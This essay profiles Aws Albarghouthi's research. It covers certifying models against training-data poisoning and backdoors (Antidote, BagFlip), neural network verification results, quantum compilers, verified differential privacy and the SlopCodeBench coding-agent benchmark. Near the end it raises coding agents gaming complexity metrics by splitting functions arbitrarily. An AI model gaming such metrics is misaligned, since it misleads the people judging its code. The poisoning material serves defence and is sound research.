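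Trees are known for changing a lot when their training data change a little, so 38 or 52 certificates out of 100 is a good result. Predictions without a certificate may be robust too, because Antidote can fail to find a proof that exists. A certified prediction can still be wrong. The certificate only rules out tampering with the training data as the cause, and only if the attacker added examples without altering or deleting existing ones. The trees were also simple, and handling the forests of many trees that companies often use would take more work.

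### From attackers to honest mistakes

The leaf calculation does not assume that anyone altered the data maliciously. The same question arises if a hospital recorded too few patients from some group, or if past employers made unfair decisions that now serve as training labels. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Anna Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) present a method that lets users describe such biases, combine them and restrict them to a particular group. The method then tries to certify that every dataset consistent with the description leads to the same prediction.

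Whether a prediction can be certified depends on the kind of bias assumed in the data. Take the leaf with seven white and three black examples again. If two examples are missing from the data, the white share lies between 7/12 and 9/12, so white remains the majority. If two labels may be wrong, the share can fall to 5/10, a tie, and the prediction can't be certified. But if only the labels of women may be wrong and the leaf contains one woman, the worst case is 6/10 and the prediction can be certified. Someone has to decide which of these descriptions is realistic, much as a user of FairSquare has to choose a population model.

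Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) also addressed attackers in *BagFlip*, with a method that works for any kind of model. It changes the training procedure instead of analysing an existing one. Many models each train on a small random sample of the data, and the final prediction is their majority vote. Suppose each model trains on 100 of the 13,007 digits, and an attacker has tampered with 64 of the digits. About 61% of the models train on no tampered examples, so the attacker can affect at most 39% of the votes. If 95% of the models vote for "seven", at least 56% would have done so without the attack.

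Others had already used this basic idea of voting on random samples. BagFlip adds random changes to the features and labels of the sampled examples, and to the input that the models classify. This lets it give certificates against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with both the training data and the input, as in the malware example. The certificates are probabilistic because nobody can train a model on every possible sample. BagFlip estimates the vote from a limited number of models and allows for a small chance that the estimate is misleading, as VeriFair does when it samples applicants.

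Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) next asked what happens when there is no certificate. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, they treated an imperfect dataset as one of many that might have been collected, and asked which predictions depend on the dataset used. They could answer this exactly for linear models with errors in the labels. A prediction from linear regression is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights do not depend on those labels. Say a loan applicant scores 0.56, the cutoff is 0.5, and each training label is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. If the two largest weights on repaid loans are 0.04 and 0.03, changing both labels to 0 lowers the score to 0.49 and the applicant loses the loan. Changing only one repaid loan's label leaves the score at 0.52 or higher, still above the cutoff.

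So the method can find fragile predictions as well as robust ones, whereas a failed proof in Antidote doesn't show whether a prediction is robust. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, the three authors found many people in real datasets for whom plausible label errors could change the prediction. Who was affected, and whether some groups were affected more than others, depended on which errors the authors allowed.

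In 2025 Meyer, Yea-Seul Kim, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, a survey of lay people's views on fairness in the general case where several equally good models disagree about a person. Respondents thought that such disagreement made the outcomes less fair, but they did not conclude that using a model was inappropriate. They strongly opposed resolving the disagreement by choosing the outcome at random or by simply going with one of the models. Developers do the second when they train one model and deploy it, perhaps without knowing that other models would have disagreed.

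### What remains out of reach

Albarghouthi ends his textbook with a chapter on open problems, and he considers finding the right specification one of the hardest and least discussed of them. Much of the research defines robustness by limiting how much each pixel, or all pixels together, may change. But a slight rotation of a picture changes many pixels by a lot, and measuring change this way may not mean much for text or source code.

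He also points out that a network is usually one part of a larger system. In a self-driving car, images pass through several layers of software before they reach the network, and other software turns its decisions into steering and braking. A proof about the network alone doesn't cover the rest of the system. The car also makes many decisions in sequence, so a proof that it stays on the road must cover any number of steps, in an environment that includes other drivers and can be modeled only roughly. Such a proof again needs invariants, which a proof about a single run of the network does not.

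The remaining problem is the size of the networks. In 2021, when the largest already had billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Albarghouthi warned that constraint solving scales poorly and that abstraction tends to lose precision with every additional step. A yearly competition now provides better evidence on this. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The next year there were 11 teams and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

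The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It uses both of the book's families of methods. It first bounds the network's output using linear relations, which are tighter than intervals. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for instance one in which a certain ReLU outputs 0 and one in which it doesn't, and bounds each case separately.

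| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks, which Albarghouthi mentions as a well-studied example, show how verification has progressed. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

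A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem on VGG-16, some of which allow only one pixel to change, but only 62% of those on vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark's designers had already cut its networks to two or three layers. They had also removed the easy problems, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but a false proof would be hard to notice because most problems with known counterexamples had been removed too.

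Verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. They hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that others can check. Such proof seems more pressing now that AI can write verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, and its makers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

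Proofs about language models still cover only small parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method meant to show that a finding about how a model processes one input also holds for all nearby inputs. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the method handled attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words, in one early layer at a time. In the second layer, it certified 47.9% of 480 cases for changes of up to 0.001, compared with 0.2% for the bounding method CROWN.

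## What have he and his students worked on since 2022?

While other researchers extended such proofs to parts of language models, Albarghouthi turned mainly to quantum computing. In June 2026 he gave a keynote, *The Rise & Collapse of a Quantum State*, at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. According to the biography PLDI published with it, he has focused on software for future quantum computers over the past few years. The biography doesn't mention machine learning, but he hasn't dropped it. Since 2022 he has also worked on privacy, partly at Amazon, and on a test of coding agents, AI systems that write software on their own.

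### Compiling programs for quantum computers

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. A quantum program is a circuit, a sequence of operations called gates that each act on one or two qubits. A quantum compiler turns the circuit a scientist writes into one that a particular machine can run. The compiled circuit should use as few gates as possible, because every gate may introduce an error. If each gate works 99% of the time, a circuit with 300 gates runs without error about 5% of the time, and one with 200 gates about 13% of the time.

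The compiler can remove some gates with rewrite rules. For example, it can delete two identical CNOT gates in a row, because each flips one qubit if another is 1, so the second undoes the first. Such rules are quick to apply, but they only cover patterns already listed. A slower method cuts out a small piece of the circuit, computes its overall effect as a table of numbers, and searches for a shorter piece with the same effect. The table has 64 entries for three qubits but more than a million for ten, so the pieces must stay small. Albarghouthi, his students Amanda Xu and Abtin Molavi, and his colleague Swamit Tannu combined the two methods in *Optimizing Quantum Circuits, Fast and Slow* (2025).

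The compiler also has to decide where to put each qubit, since on many machines a two-qubit gate works only on neighbours. Suppose three qubits A, B and C sit in a row, and the program applies a CNOT to A and B, then to B and C, then to A and C. No ordering of the row makes all three pairs adjacent. The compiler can swap B and C after the second gate, but a swap takes three CNOT gates, which brings the total from three to six. The first gate of the swap is identical to the gate just before it, so the two cancel, leaving four gates.

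Twenty qubits can start in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different arrangements, too many to try one by one. In *Qubit Mapping and Routing via MaxSAT* (2022), the group gave this problem to a MaxSAT solver, a relative of the SMT solver. A MaxSAT solver satisfies every required condition and as many optional ones as it can. One required condition is that two qubits are neighbours whenever a gate acts on both, and the optional ones discourage exchanges.

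Quantum machines differ in their gates and layouts, and writing a new compiler for each would take a lot of work. The group has therefore tried to generate parts of the compiler automatically, again using program synthesis. It did this for circuit optimisers in 2023. *Generating Compilers for Qubit Mapping and Routing*, a 2026 conference paper listed on Researchr's *Aws Albarghouthi* page, does the same for the placement of qubits. The group also released its own compiler, wisq, in February 2025, according to his page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

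It is much easier to say what a quantum compiler should do than what a fair hiring program should do. The compiled circuit must have the same effect as the original, up to a small stated error.

### Amazon and proofs about privacy

Albarghouthi became a tenured associate professor in 2021. In 2022 he won a university-wide teaching award and was a visiting academic at Amazon Web Services. He told Levin (2022), in *Aws Albarghouthi wins Class of 1955 Teaching Excellence Award*, that it was a privilege to introduce students to "the beautiful ideas that computer scientists have discovered". In 2023–24 he took leave from Madison to work at Amazon Web Services as a principal applied scientist, and since 2025 he has been an Amazon Scholar alongside his university post.

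His main publication with Amazon colleagues is about differential privacy, a subject he had worked on since at least 2018. Removing names from a database does little to protect the people in it, since birth date, gender and postal code together are enough to identify 87% of Americans. Differential privacy instead requires that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by no more than a fixed factor. Let M be a procedure that computes a statistic and adds random noise. For any two databases t and t′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, M must satisfy

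Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with some mutation, plus noise. The noise is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step. If the true count is 10, the hospital publishes "11" with probability 1/6. If one more patient has the mutation, that probability rises to 1/3. No number is more than twice as likely in one case as in the other, so e^ε is 2, and anyone who sees the number learns little about that patient.

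This can be proved for all results at once with a coupling, which pairs each run on one database with a run on the other that gives the same result. A run with count 10 and noise k is paired with a run with count 11 and noise k − 1. Both publish 10 + k, and the two noise values are one step apart, so neither is more than twice as likely as the other. A realistic algorithm may draw noise many times, perhaps in a loop, and the proof has to pair every draw while keeping the combined factor within the limit. Albarghouthi and Justin Hsu automated the search for such proofs in *Synthesizing Coupling Proofs of Differential Privacy* (2018).

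A proof of this kind assumes that the program draws the noise exactly as the mathematics specifies. Real programs often don't, because they usually work with rounded numbers. Rounding may make some results possible for a count of 11 but impossible for a count of 10, and publishing one of those results would reveal the extra patient. Researchers have built attacks that exploit rounding errors.

*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap with a library called SampCert. Albarghouthi is one of the paper's ten authors, eight of whom worked at Amazon. SampCert draws whole-number noise using exact fractions. The team wrote more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. They proved that their programs for two standard kinds of noise, Laplace and Gaussian, produce exactly the intended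 probabilities, and that adding this noise makes a statistic differentially private.

The programs contain loops that repeat until some random event happens, and the team found a way to handle them without searching for an invariant. Take a program that tosses a coin until it gets heads and returns the number of tosses. If we cut it off after three tosses, it has returned 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the remaining 1/8 is the probability that it hasn't finished. This remainder shrinks toward zero as we allow more tosses. The team described the loop by the limit of these partial distributions, which is easier to reason about than an invariant with probabilities in it.

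Differential privacy has several competing definitions. The strictest, given above, limits the worst-case privacy loss, while a popular alternative called zero-concentrated differential privacy limits an average. SampCert lists rules that any acceptable definition must obey, such as that the privacy losses of two published statistics add up. A proof that uses only these rules holds for both definitions. FairSquare also leaves the choice of definition to the user, but the definitions in SampCert have much more in common with each other.

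Unlike FairSquare, SampCert has reached a commercial product. Amazon Web Services uses its verified code in a differential privacy service. The code runs faster than an earlier program by the researchers who designed the Gaussian method. Users still have to trust the program that translates the Lean code into the code Amazon runs, though the team kept that translation simple by building everything from four basic operations. A company using the code must also choose ε, and if it sets ε very high, it satisfies the definition but protects hardly anyone.

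Xu interned at Amazon in 2023 and worked on database correctness with Ankush Desai and Lauren Pick, Albarghouthi's postdoctoral fellow. The three published *Checking Observational Correctness of Database Systems* with Albarghouthi and Sanjit Seshia in 2025.

### Students, a blog and a podcast

Most of the students who worked on the fairness and robustness papers have left Madison. The table lists their first jobs afterwards, along with those of other doctoral students and Pick. D'Antoni co-supervised three of them.

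| Name | Years in the group | First job afterwards | Co-supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin Smith | 2014–2020 | postdoctoral fellow, University of Texas at Austin | none listed |
| Samuel Drews | 2015–2021 | software engineer, Facebook | Loris D'Antoni |
| Jinman Zhao | 2016–2021 | scientist, Amazon Web Services | Somesh Jha |
| David Porfirio | 2016–2022 | researcher, Naval Research Laboratory | Bilge Mutlu |
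| Yuhao Zhang | 2019–2024 | scientist, Amazon Web Services | Loris D'Antoni |
| Anna Meyer | 2020–2025 | assistant professor, Carleton College | Loris D'Antoni |
| Lauren Pick (postdoctoral fellow) | 2022–2024 | assistant professor, Chinese University of Hong Kong | none listed |

Albarghouthi also co-edits the blog of SIGPLAN, an association of programming-language researchers, with Adrian Sampson of Cornell. In June 2025 SIGPLAN (2025) announced that the two were hosting *Current Continuation*, a podcast of interviews with people in the field. The first guests were Ranjit Jhala, who works on program verification, and Satnam Singh of the chip company Groq. Albarghouthi does not appear to have made any public statement about AI risk or AI regulation since 2022, but he and his students have published a good deal of evidence on AI-written code.

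### Coding agents that have to live with their own code

This work grew out of a collaboration with Frederic Sala, a machine-learning researcher at Madison. In 2021 the two received a $900,000 grant to apply program synthesis to weak supervision, a way of labelling training data with rough rules instead of by hand. A rule might label any email containing "free money" as spam. In 2022, with Sala's student Nicholas Roberts and others, they published a benchmark for methods that create such labels automatically, starting from 100 hand-labelled examples.

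Their best-known joint project is *SlopCodeBench*, a coding benchmark led by Gabriel Orlanski, one of Albarghouthi's doctoral students. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) published it in March 2026 and later expanded it. "Slop" is slang for the bloated code that AI systems often produce. Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task and check whether the result works, so the agent never has to extend what it wrote. SlopCodeBench has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation.

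In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version has to handle only Python. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole first version may have to rewrite most of it at the second checkpoint. The requirements describe only the tool's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design, and it never sees the tests.

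An agent solves a checkpoint only if its program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. GPT 5.5 did best of the 15 models in the paper, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%), and no model solved any problem from beginning to end. The standard is harsh because an agent that misses one unusual case at the first checkpoint fails all the later ones unless it happens to fix the mistake. GPT 5.5 solved 28.1% if we count only the tests for the new features, and 66.8% if we count only those for the main functions described in the requirements.

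Those figures are already out of date. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the project, keeps a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes newer models, though not yet GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The last two columns show the benchmark's measures of code quality, where lower is better.

| Model | All tests | New features only | Main functions only | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion | Verbosity |
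|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6 Astra (highest effort listed) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | $7.91 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT 6 Astra solved 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT 5.5. Each row comes from a single run, so a difference that small may be luck. The newer models implement the main functions more often, but they have made little progress on getting everything right.

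Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in complicated functions. A function's complexity is roughly its number of branches plus one. Orlanski and colleagues multiply this by the square root of the function's number of lines to get its "mass". Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 2 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 2 × 5 = 10 each, or 100 together. Erosion is then 200/300, or about 0.67.

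Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as writing "a < b and b < c" where Python allows "a < b < c".

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write one helper function.

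For comparison, the team measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, against 0.34 and 0.19 for the projects. Erosion also rose in 53% of the projects, but it rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. That rate is hard to interpret because one checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a typical change to a large project barely moves its average. The difference in levels is more convincing, though GPT 6 Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is now below the projects' average. Its erosion is still well above theirs.

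Asking for better code helps only partly. When the team's instructions listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But it solved only 18 checkpoints instead of 29, and in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, suggests that training may contribute to the verbosity, because some common methods reward longer answers. Nobody has yet tested this directly on code quality.

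Neither measure is a specification in the sense of Albarghouthi's earlier work. An agent could reduce its erosion to zero by splitting every long function arbitrarily, without making the code easier to maintain. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) provides some evidence on whether agents do this. It tested how agents respond to feedback on the complexity of their code, on SlopCodeBench and other benchmarks. A manual review of the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM models found that in 17 of them the agent had divided the code into named parts that could be tested separately.
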